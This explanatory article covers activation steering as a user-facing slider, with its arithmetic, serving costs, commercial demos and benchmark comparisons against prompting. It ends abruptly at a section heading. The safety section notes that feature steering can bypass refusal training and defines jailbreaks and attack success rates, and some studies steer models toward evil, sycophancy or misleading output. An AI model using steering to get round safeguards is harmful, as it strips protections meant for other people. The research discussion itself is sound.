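# Activation steering as a control for end users of AI systems

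## What activation steering is and what a user control would change

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs. Software adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes as it processes text. This can make the model write more warmly, suggest cheaper restaurants, or refuse fewer requests. The model's weights (the values it acquired in training) and the user's prompt stay the same. Researchers have mostly used the technique to study models and make them safer. But a single number sets the strength of the effect, so it is easy to connect to a slider, and at least two research groups have now given such sliders to ordinary users. Whether companies should offer them, for which purposes and within what limits, is still an open question.

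### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms of a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector, computes something, and adds its result back in. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and the layers between them process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token based on these scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

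These intermediate numbers are called "activations". The residual stream is a convenient place to change them because it is just the sum of the embedding and whatever the layers have added so far. Adding another term is the same kind of operation the layers perform. Elhage and colleagues also point out that added information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a change made at a middle layer can still affect the final layers. The stream's vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which lets layers keep different information in different directions.

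### The steering formula

Write *h* for the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Steering replaces it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here *v* is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The remaining layers then compute the next-token probabilities from the altered state, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. The most common way to compute *v* is to take the average activations on text that shows a trait and subtract the average on text that doesn't.

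Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose *h* = (2, 1), and suppose that the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8) tracks formality. To read off how formal the current state is, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The same calculation with the direction (0.8, −0.6), which lies at right angles to *v*, gives 1. Now vary α:

| α | *h* + α*v* | Reading along *v* | Reading at right angles to *v* |
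| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | (−1, −3) | −3 | 1 |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| +5 | (5, 5) | 7 | 1 |
| +10 | (8, 9) | 12 | 1 |

The sign of α determines which way the state moves, and the magnitude of α determines how far. At zero the model is unsteered, so zero is the natural default for a slider and control condition for an experiment.

In this example *v* has length 1, so α = 5 moves the reading by 5. With a vector twice as long, (1.2, 1.6), the same α = 5 would give the result in the table's last row. Researchers don't agree on a convention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a vector of length 1 and adds it at layer 40, at every token position. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps the vector's length as computed from the data and adds it about two thirds of the way up the model, at the last token of the prompt only. A strength of 5 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the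 vector's length and where it is added. A slider marked from −100 to +100 also depends on a conversion that somebody chose and the user can't see.

The table also makes steering look more predictable than it is, because it shows changes in *h* rather than in the text users see. The layers above the intervention are not linear, so doubling the push won't necessarily double the formality. In a real model, the direction for formality probably also overlaps with directions for other traits, perhaps length or politeness, so steering would change those too.

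### Features, and the assumption behind a labeled dial

A slider needs a label, so somebody has to know what *v* stands for. One route is to start from a trait and collect examples of it. The other is to start from the activations and look for directions that people can interpret. The usual tool for that is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that takes activations apart. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum:

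$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a direction, which researchers call a feature, *f<sub>i</sub>* measures how active that feature currently is, and *b* is a constant. Training penalizes both bad reconstructions and activity, which pushes most of the *f<sub>i</sub>* to zero. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have missed as much as a third of what the model was computing.

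Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues steered with features by "clamping" them, which means holding *f<sub>i</sub>* at a chosen value whatever the input. This is equivalent to adding α*d<sub>i</sub>* in the steering formula, where α is the chosen value minus the value the feature would otherwise have had, so α varies from token to token. One feature responded to errors in computer code. Clamping it to three times its normal maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. When the program had a bug, clamping the feature to a large negative value made the model predict the output that the program would have given without the bug.

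A dial labeled "formality" relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives a version in which a property corresponds at least roughly to a single direction, and the reading along that direction rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features work this way, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form is false because language models represent some features differently, such as the days of the week, which they arrange in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". Much of the work on steering vectors and autoencoders assumes the hypothesis without testing it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, John Hewitt (2026)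 advises against this, having trained one direction that steers for four different tasks at four strengths.

Lee and colleagues want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish between whether an observer can read a property from a direction in the activations and whether the model uses that direction to produce output. A dial works only if the model uses the direction. On this view, a label is a claim about one model at one layer, so a provider that swaps in a new model has to check the label again.

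### Four places where control can act

People already control language models by other means. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research, sort the methods by where they act. (They use "steering" for any lightweight, deliberate control of a model, so activation steering is one kind among several.)

| Where control acts | What changes | Example |
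| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The text that enters the model | Prompting |
| Structure | The model's weights or architecture | Fine-tuning |
| State | Activations or attention during a run | Activation steering |
| Output | The procedure that selects the next tokens | Ruling out certain tokens |

Prompting means giving instructions in the input text. The user may type them, or a business may put them before the conversation in a system prompt. Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples, which changes the weights. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect of activation steering lasts only while the software keeps adding the vector. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters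 unchanged and takes little compute to apply. It can also be combined with prompting.

Chatbot users today control the model mostly through what they type. A steering slider would also let them change the model's internal state directly. They could choose how strongly to apply a preference without having to put it into words, and the setting would hold from one prompt to the next. Because the slider adds a vector to the model's activations partway through its computation, there is no written request for the model to misread or decline.

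### Who holds the dial

The public first talked to a steered model on a large scale in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The same week, Anthropic put a version with that feature turned up, called Golden Gate Claude, on its website for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic stressed that it had not added a system prompt or fine-tuned the model in the traditional way.

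Visitors opened the demonstration by clicking a bridge logo, and they could only turn the steering on or off. The provider, the company that runs the model, had chosen the feature and set its strength.

A developer, meaning a business or programmer who builds on a model, can also control the steering strength. In the IBM toolkit, the developer sets the strength in the code. Miehling and colleagues set it to −10 at layer 15 of a small Llama model to make the model less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. Ember, a service from the startup Goodfire, sold developers this kind of access. People who use the finished application see only the result. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, one person with the technical skill can be provider, developer and user at once. Other users can adjust the steering only if a provider or developer builds a control for them.

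Proposals to give the end user that dial concern personalization, tone and safety filtering.

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) applies steering to personalization. Users set a preference on a scale, so that a question about where to eat dinner brings up Michelin-starred restaurants at +100 (luxury) and casual chains at −100 (budget). In one hypothetical example, a woman on a low income tells the chatbot that she wants to treat herself. If the chatbot took this literally, it could suggest a restaurant far beyond her means. With a budget vector applied, it would instead suggest places at the upper end of what she can afford.

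Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, built a writing tool for adjusting tone. It samples several answers to the user's prompt, finds the main directions in which their activations differ, labels those directions and shows them as sliders beside the draft. The two reason that writers often can't name the change they want until they see it. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) applies the idea to personality traits and reports that simply adding several vectors at once often makes them interfere with each other and worsens the output, a problem any panel of sliders will face.

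Tone and restaurant preferences mostly concern the person who sets them, but safety filtering also protects other people. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) surveys work that includes steering models toward safe responses without blanket refusal, which a provider could plausibly want. But Templeton and colleagues report that feature steering can also get around a model's safeguards. Miehling and colleagues make a similar point about their own toolkit, saying that the risk of misuse depends on who is in control.

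### Refusals and how researchers measure them

Steering affects refusal training more directly than it affects other safeguards. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the traditional version, in which the model learns either to comply fully or to refuse outright. This works well on openly malicious requests and badly on ambiguous ones. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, and who may be planning a holiday display or building explosives. With GPT-5, the company began training for the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. Developers also filter what enters and leaves the model, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* recounts. A filter that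 reads finished text can keep working when the model is steered, but refusal training acts through the same activations that steering alters.

A jailbreak is an input written to get a harmful answer past these safeguards. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured it by running six kinds of jailbreak on 200 harmful prompts and counting the responses that a classifier judged harmful. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes false refusals to harmless cues in the training examples, which become associated with refusal along with the harmful content. Both rates depend on the judge. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model got 100 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.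 The success rate was 100% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but about 42% by the author's own, admittedly subjective, reading of the answers. A change in either rate after steering is therefore informative only if the same judge scored the model before and after.

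## Who can offer steering, and what happened to those who did

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so only the provider, or someone running an open-weight model, can offer it. A business that uses another company's model through an ordinary API (an interface that lets programs send text and get text back) doesn't have that access unless the provider sells it, as Goodfire did with Ember for a little over a year.

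Even people who run a model themselves may not be able to steer it. Companies usually serve models with an inference engine, software that maximizes how much text the hardware can generate. vLLM is a popular open-source engine. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v1* that engines save money by dropping features that researchers rely on during development, and that vLLM alone doesn't let anyone read or change the activations. Their team at IBM wrote a plug-in to restore that access after a colleague asked whether their techniques worked on vLLM.

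### Serving different settings at once

Suppose Ana has set a warmth slider to +5, Ben has set it to −5 and Carla has left it at zero. Graphics processors (GPUs) are most efficient when they handle many tokens together, so the engine sends all three requests through the layers in one batch. If the software added Ana's vector to the whole batch, Ben would get a warm answer too.

Alan Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in that the UK government publishes, solves this with bookkeeping:

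1. Each request arrives with its own vector, strength and choice of layers.
2. The plug-in sends the vector to every GPU that holds part of the model.
3. When the engine has assembled a batch, the plug-in looks up where each request's tokens begin and end.
4. At the chosen layer, it adds Ana's vector to Ana's tokens and Ben's to Ben's, and leaves Carla's alone.

Model size is in principle no obstacle to steering. The plug-in's announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, reports running it on models of up to a trillion parameters across several machines, although that task involved reading activations rather than changing them.

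Stored computation causes more trouble. For every token, each attention layer computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The engine keeps them in a "KV cache" so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. It can also reuse them across requests, so if a thousand conversations start with the same long system prompt, the engine can process that prompt just once. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls this "almost a free lunch", since it saves work without changing the output.

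That stops being true when users have different steering settings. If the software adds a vector at layer 15 while the model reads the prompt, the keys and values in all later layers change. The keys and values stored for Ana's system prompt are then wrong for Ben, even though the text is identical. vLLM recognizes reusable blocks of text by a fingerprint, which it computes from the tokens in the block, the previous block's fingerprint, and extras such as the identity of a LoRA add-on. Steering isn't among the extras that the documentation lists, so an operator would have to include it. One option is the "cache salt", a string that vLLM mixes into the first block's fingerprint, which changes every later one. With a different salt for each setting, Ana and Ben would no longer share any cached blocks.

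This is safe but wasteful. Three sliders with five positions each allow 125 settings, so the engine might have to process and store the same system prompt 125 times. When a user moves a slider in the middle of a conversation, the engine has to reprocess the conversation so far or continue from activations it computed under the old setting. A provider could steer only the tokens the model writes, which would keep the system prompt shareable, but the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt, so the problem returns for everything after the first answer.

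### What steering costs to run

In theory, adding a steering vector takes almost no extra computation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts the operations. For a residual stream with *n* entries, scaling a vector and adding it takes 2*n* operations per token, or *n* if the software scales the vector in advance. The rest of a layer takes about 24*n*² operations, not counting attention to earlier tokens. With *n* = 4,096, steering one layer adds about 1/49,000 to that layer's computation. A steering prompt takes more computation by this count, because the model has to process the extra tokens and then attend to them with every word it writes. A longer prompt also uses more memory, as *On representation steering* points out, while a steering vector stays the same size.

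In tests, steering slows generation much more than the arithmetic suggests, probably because it interrupts a carefully optimized routine. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built a steering framework on top of vLLM and timed it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one GPU. They used vectors filled with zeros to keep the output the same length and measure only the overhead of steering. The table shows the loss of speed compared with plain vLLM for short answers (up to 128 tokens) and long ones (up to 2,048).

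| Steering | Batch, short answers | Batch, long answers | Single request, short answer | Single request, long answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vector, one layer | 10% | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| One vector, all 28 layers | 12% | 6% | 21% | 16% |
| Three vectors, all 28 layers | 19% | 9% | 34% | 23% |

A single user would hardly notice the slowdown, because even in the worst case the model wrote 44 tokens per second, faster than most people read. But a provider that loses 12% of its throughput has to buy about 14% more hardware to serve the same traffic. I expect a larger model would lose a smaller share of its throughput, because each layer does more computation for each vector added, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one.

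How much steering slows a model also depends heavily on the software. Older steering frameworks were 11 to 22 times slower than EasySteer on long batched answers. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), activation steering took about 15 milliseconds per token on a newer GPU, compared with 10 without it, and the gap grew with larger batches. The paper's alternative, changing the stored keys and values once after the model has read the prompt, added almost no delay. The November 2026 version of IBM's plug-in builds steering into the engine's pre-recorded sequences of GPU operations. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining delay as small but give no figure. They warn developers that changing too many activations can slow the engine significantly.

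Replacing the model may create more work for the provider, because it has to remake the vectors as well as recheck the labels. The finance company Ramp ran into this when it moved a steering demo from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to Google's Gemma 3 27B, according to Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*. Qwen's residual stream has 3,584 entries and Gemma's has 5,376, so the old vectors couldn't be added to the new model. The team also had to choose new layers and strengths. Two models with equally wide streams would still have learned different directions. With new models coming out every few weeks, a provider would have to remake and retest every slider at each upgrade, while a written instruction such as "be concise" usually needs little or no change.

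### Goodfire's Ember

Goodfire tried to turn steering into a business. In November 2024, after a research preview, its post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* described uses for customers. Developers can prompt a model to be concise, but Goodfire argued that prompting tends to force a yes-or-no choice, and presented a chart in which average response length varied with steering strength. A company with ten customer segments could adjust a few features for each one instead of maintaining ten prompts. End users could have sliders for the assistant's communication style. Goodfire also suggested conditional uses, such as a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that the customer is angry.

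The post oversold some of this. It said that prompting alone couldn't achieve any of its proposed interactions, including sliders, but a program can easily translate a slider position into a sentence such as "answer in about fifty words". Ten sets of feature strengths also need maintenance. Goodfire acknowledged that steering can't give a model new knowledge and recommended fine-tuning for that. It also reported that its customers preferred to change prompts and move to newer models quickly rather than fine-tune. That preference also counts against steering if every move to a newer model requires new features.

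Ember followed in December 2024. Goodfire called it the first hosted API for inspecting and changing what happens inside models, though Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, claims to have hosted one since March 2024. Ember hosted two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, so developers didn't need their own hardware. Its early partners included the Japanese company Rakuten and the AI safety company Apollo Research. Researchers later built an experimental user interface on the service.

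Goodfire's *Quickstart* described three ways for developers to find features to steer with. Feature search searched feature labels for a word such as "funny". Contrastive search compared two sets of example conversations and returned the features that distinguished them. With Auto Steer, the developer only described the desired behavior, and Ember picked the features and strengths. Developers could also make an edit conditional, for example so that the model told jokes only while talking like a pirate, or stop the answer if the pirate features grew too strong. They could send the edits with each request, so a developer could have connected them to a slider in an app.

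Auto Steer was the most convenient of the three and the most relevant to ordinary users, who can't be expected to browse a catalog of features. It worked in four steps:

1. It generated examples that showed the requested behavior and examples that didn't.
2. It used Goodfire's sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguished the two groups.
3. It optimized how active each of those features should be.
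4. It returned a short list of features with their strengths.

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its 2024 post: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." The notice gives no reason, and low demand, running costs, poor results or a change of strategy could each explain it. The company was still working on interpretability. Its posts from the same month cover a new funding round and a system for collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

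### Auto Steer against prompting

Eitan Sprejer tested Auto Steer twice, with somewhat different results. The first test, a week-long project from January 2025, appeared as the forum post *Mind the Coherence Gap*. It covered ten goals, such as "be funny", with 30 prompts each, on both of Ember's model sizes. Many prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a story about a cat. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers on a five-point scale. For most goals, adding the goal to the end of the prompt changed the model's behavior at least as much as Auto Steer did. It also kept the text coherent, while Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. When asked for a story about a magical forest and steered toward creativity, the model wrote "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas" and continued in the same way.

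The post also reports a test in which a Llama model chose three features from the top ten search results. On the larger model, this method beat Auto Steer on both measures, so some of Auto Steer's problems probably came from how it picked features and strengths.

The second, larger test, in *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), used 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. The models had to reason in writing before answering, which gave the steering some text to act on. The test covered 14 steering goals, most of them harmless (professional, empathetic, concise) and a few with some bearing on safety (persuasive, misleading). Four methods were tested for each goal, producing 9,576 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini again scored behavior and coherence out of 5, and accuracy was the share of questions answered correctly.

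| Model | Measure | No instruction | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | Behavior | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Behavior | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

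This time Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the small model and 13.5 on the large one. Accuracy fell most with emotional and expressive styles. "Educational and accessible", a setting a student might want, brought the small model down to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would get. "Concise" did much better, at 60.8%. Answers without the required answer tag counted as wrong, so part of the drop comes from models not giving a proper answer.

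Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance, but I think the table supports a weaker claim. Prompting preserved the large model's accuracy but barely changed its behavior, raising the behavior score by only 0.02. The prompts were simple, and a carefully written system prompt might have changed the behavior more. The exam questions probably also explain much of the disagreement with the earlier post, because a one-line request to be funny can change a story about a cat more than an answer to a physics problem.

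Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength, which is the biggest gap in their evidence for a slider. The default was a reasonable choice because users would meet it first, but the results don't show whether half the strength would have kept most of the intended effect with much weaker side effects. The behavior scores are a discouraging hint, because they clustered at 1 and 5. Steering mostly either failed or succeeded completely on a given question, whereas a slider should produce something in between. Both tests also used one company's way of choosing features, and a vector made by difference of means might do better or worse.

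### Ramp's Steer and other public demos

Anyone can still try steering on public websites. On Neuronpedia, visitors can steer chat and reasoning models with features or their own vectors, and set the strength. They can search a catalog of more than 50 million features and vectors. In *FLAS*, a demo from 2026, visitors type a phrase such as "talk like a pirate" instead of searching a catalog, then choose a strength. A small Gemma model follows the phrase without any training for that particular concept. Both sites suit people curious about steering, but neither is a general-purpose assistant.

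Ramp's Steer comes closer to a consumer product. It began with a model steered so strongly toward expense management that its output compared changes in the weather to changes in reimbursement cycles. The team then let users submit any concept. For each one, the system writes about 70 pairs of sentences that differ only in topic, such as tracking receipts and tracking workouts, and makes a vector from them in the usual way. The user can then chat with the steered model.

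The first version, on Qwen, broke easily. A model steered toward pizza would put half a sentence of Chinese in an English answer. The team had also chosen three strengths that worked for the concept "Ramp" and reused them for every other concept. A strength that slightly steered the model toward expense management could ruin its answers when the concept was 17th-century Dutch painting.

After the switch to Gemma, the team ran a systematic search. It tried eight sets of layers, five strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, four concepts and eight prompts, which makes 1,280 generated answers (not 1,280 configurations). A language model judged each one. The choice of layers mattered enormously:

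| Layers steered | Strength | Unusable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five spread-out layers (23, 29, 35, 41, 47) | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twelve consecutive late layers | 0.55 | 83% |
| All 38 candidate layers | 0.35 | 73% |

Adding a vector at more layers is a bigger intervention at the same nominal strength, so the comparison reflects the size of the intervention as well as the choice of layers. By the stated design, each percentage is based on about 30 answers. The post is also careless in places. Its summary table reports results for Gemma 2 9B, which the rest of the text never mentions. Ramp Labs says it used the search to pick a practical default, not to establish a general law.

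Steer uses the five layers and gives users three presets instead of a continuous slider. For Gemma, these are 0.55, 0.75 and 1.0, so the "strong" preset is outside the range of the reported search. A preset's effect still depends on the concept. "Marine biology" produced a long vector and "absurdism" a short one, so the same setting oversteered the model toward the first and barely steered it toward the second. Scaling all vectors to the same length would correct for this difference, but the strength at which oversteering begins might still vary by concept.

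Ramp also had to pay for a 27-billion-parameter model that was unused most of the time. It couldn't justify keeping GPUs running for an experiment with no revenue, but loading the model from scratch made the first visitor wait one to two minutes. Restoring a saved snapshot of the GPU's memory cut the wait to 5 to 12 seconds. A small developer who leaves an ordinary API to offer steering would probably have the same problem, unlike a company that already serves its own model to many customers.

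### Tools for people who run their own models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can steer it without permission. The IBM toolkit that Miehling and colleagues built works with models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and can combine several kinds of steering with prompting or fine-tuning. EasySteer, which is also open-source, comes with ready-made vectors for eight areas, including safety, personality and writing style. It also has a web page where users can chat with a steered model and compare its answers with the unsteered ones.

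These tools make it easy to apply a vector, but not necessarily to get a good result. In one of EasySteer's examples, the user asks the model to comfort Alice, whose dog has died. With a happiness vector switched on, the model offers condolences and then calls losing a pet "a very special and joyful occasion". The vector made the response happier, as its label indicates, but a user who had turned up a "cheerful" slider the week before would have no reason to expect this answer.

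### Tone settings in mainstream chatbots

Most people will never run their own model, and the tone controls they know are menus in commercial chatbots. During 2025, for example, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a choice of preset personalities and later added separate settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A provider could build such a menu with activation steering, but it could also add a short instruction for the chosen option to the system prompt or send the request to a fine-tuned version of the model. Users can't tell from the menu which method the provider uses.

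A provider can also steer a model without giving users any control, as Anthropic did for safety purposes with Claude Fable 5. So a warmth setting is evidence that a company thinks its users want to adjust warmth, but it isn't evidence of whether steering would work better than a sentence in the prompt.

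## Choosing between steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Since January 2025, several research teams have compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks. Prompting usually did best because it had a strong effect and few side effects. But steering did best on broad traits such as personality, which most of the proposed sliders would control. None of the teams tested prompting controlled by a slider.

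### AxBench

Earlier steering benchmarks covered only a few methods on a small scale. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family. The steering methods learned each concept from 72 responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include it and 72 ordinary responses for contrast. Fine-tuning used only the responses that included the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which the researchers put before the user's request.

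The models then answered ten everyday requests per concept. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (*C*), for relevance to the request (*R*) and for fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{R} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent and relevant answer with only a hint of the concept gets 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. An answer that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the request gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This suits a test of steering because it's easy to make a model talk about bridges if it doesn't also have to answer the question.

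| Method | 2B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 20 | Average over both models and two layers each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.714 | not run | 0.676 (2B only) |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

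In AxBench, prompting beat every steering method, and LoReFT, a fine-tuning method, came second. LoReFT trains small edits to the model's activations, so later work counts it as steering instead. Among the methods AxBench counts as steering, Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 scored highest. It trains the steering vector on the examples, and it scored more than twice as high as difference of means, which only averages activations.

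The comparison favored steering in one respect. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that worked best on half of the requests, and scored it on the other half, but they gave prompting and fine-tuning only one attempt. Steering still did worse, and increasing the strength made the answers less relevant for every steering method.

AxBench is a weaker guide to tone settings than its size suggests. Its concepts came from automatic labels for autoencoder features, and these labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. AxBench also instructed the model to bring up the concept even where it didn't fit, which resembles Golden Gate Claude more than a warmth slider.

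### Broad traits and exact wording

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets much closer to what users might want. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and features of language, with eight targets in each at three levels of detail. In the personality domain, a broad target is to express autonomy, a narrower one is to do so by describing decisions as self-made, and the narrowest is to use the word "self-authored". GPT-4.1-mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for matching the target, following the request and fluency, and the researchers again took the harmonic mean.

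On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 3.1 overall. Difference of means got 1.98, and RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, got 2.56. Averaging the scores for the three domains shows where the gap comes from:

| Method (Gemma-2-9B) | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
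| Prompting, instruction only | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompting with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

On broad traits, difference of means, the simplest steering method, did as well as prompting. It scored higher than the plain instruction on personality (3.10 against 2.99) and language features (2.98 against 2.72), but lower on sentiment. It had practically no effect on exact wording, where it scored 0.09, hardly more than the model with no control. The paper's text gives slightly different averages for this method, 2.76 on broad traits and 0.07 on exact wording, but the pattern is the same. Training the vector helped a lot with exact wording, though RePS still scored far below a sentence telling the model which word to use.

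The tie on broad traits holds less well on the other two models. Prompting with three examples averaged 3.08 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 3.33 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the better steering method averaged 2.79 and 2.87. Xu and colleagues tested only single questions with one target at a time. Steering is harder in a chat with both a warmth slider and a length slider, and prompting may be too.

SteerEval found that steering does worst on narrow targets, which probably explains part of AxBench's result, since many of AxBench's concepts are narrow. A provider should expect a vector for "end every answer with a question" to fail, but shouldn't conclude from AxBench that a vector for "warm" would fail too.

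### Steering that imitates a prompt

If prompting works better, a steering method could try to copy its effect. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start by measuring how a prompt changes the model's activations. They take an answer that the model wrote under an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and run the same text through the model twice, with and without the instruction in the prompt. Subtracting the activations without the instruction from those with it gives the change that the instruction made at each token.

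This change was very uneven. With the sycophancy prompt, it was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery, and close to zero at many other tokens. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it makes large changes where a prompt would make almost none. This may be one reason it damages the text.

Prompt Steering Replacement, or PSR, makes the strength depend on the token:

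$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

As before, *v* is the steering vector and α is the overall strength, which a slider could still set. Training sets the list of numbers *w* and the constant *b*. At each token, the software multiplies *w* by the current activations entry by entry, sums the products, and adds *b*. If the result is 3 at the start of a sentence, the software adds 3α*v* to the activations there, and if it is −2 at the next token, the software adds nothing.

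Training takes four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions with the steering instruction in its prompt.
2. Judges discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the trait.
3. The software runs the remaining answers through the model without the instruction, but with PSR.
4. It adjusts *v*, *w* and *b* until the activations resemble those that the instruction produced.

Because of the second step, PSR learns only from cases where prompting succeeded, so it could in principle do better than the prompt it copies. The best version does this at every layer.

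In one set of tests, Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as prompted text, then compared how strongly the traits appeared with each method, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Prompting | PSR, all layers | Imitation with constant strength, all layers | Difference of means, one layer |
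| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 91.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 34.8 |

PSR beat prompting on all three models, but the difference was large only on Qwen. In the middle columns, vectors that imitate the prompt at every layer, but with the same strength at each token, did nearly as well as PSR. So most of the improvement over difference of means seems to come from imitating the prompt throughout the model rather than from varying the strength by token. Varying the strength mattered more when the method could steer only one layer.

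PSR also scored higher than prompting on AxBench, with 0.871 against 0.731 on the small model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one, but the small model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Prompting worked much better for formatting instructions on the larger Gemma model, which followed 85.7% of them when prompted and 71.9% with the better version of PSR. The two methods performed similarly on three other models.

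The formatting tests are also the best argument for using prompting and steering together. Adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised the share of instructions followed from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini, from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral 7B, and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Mistral's coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5, while Gemma lost almost no coherence.

### Counting more side effects

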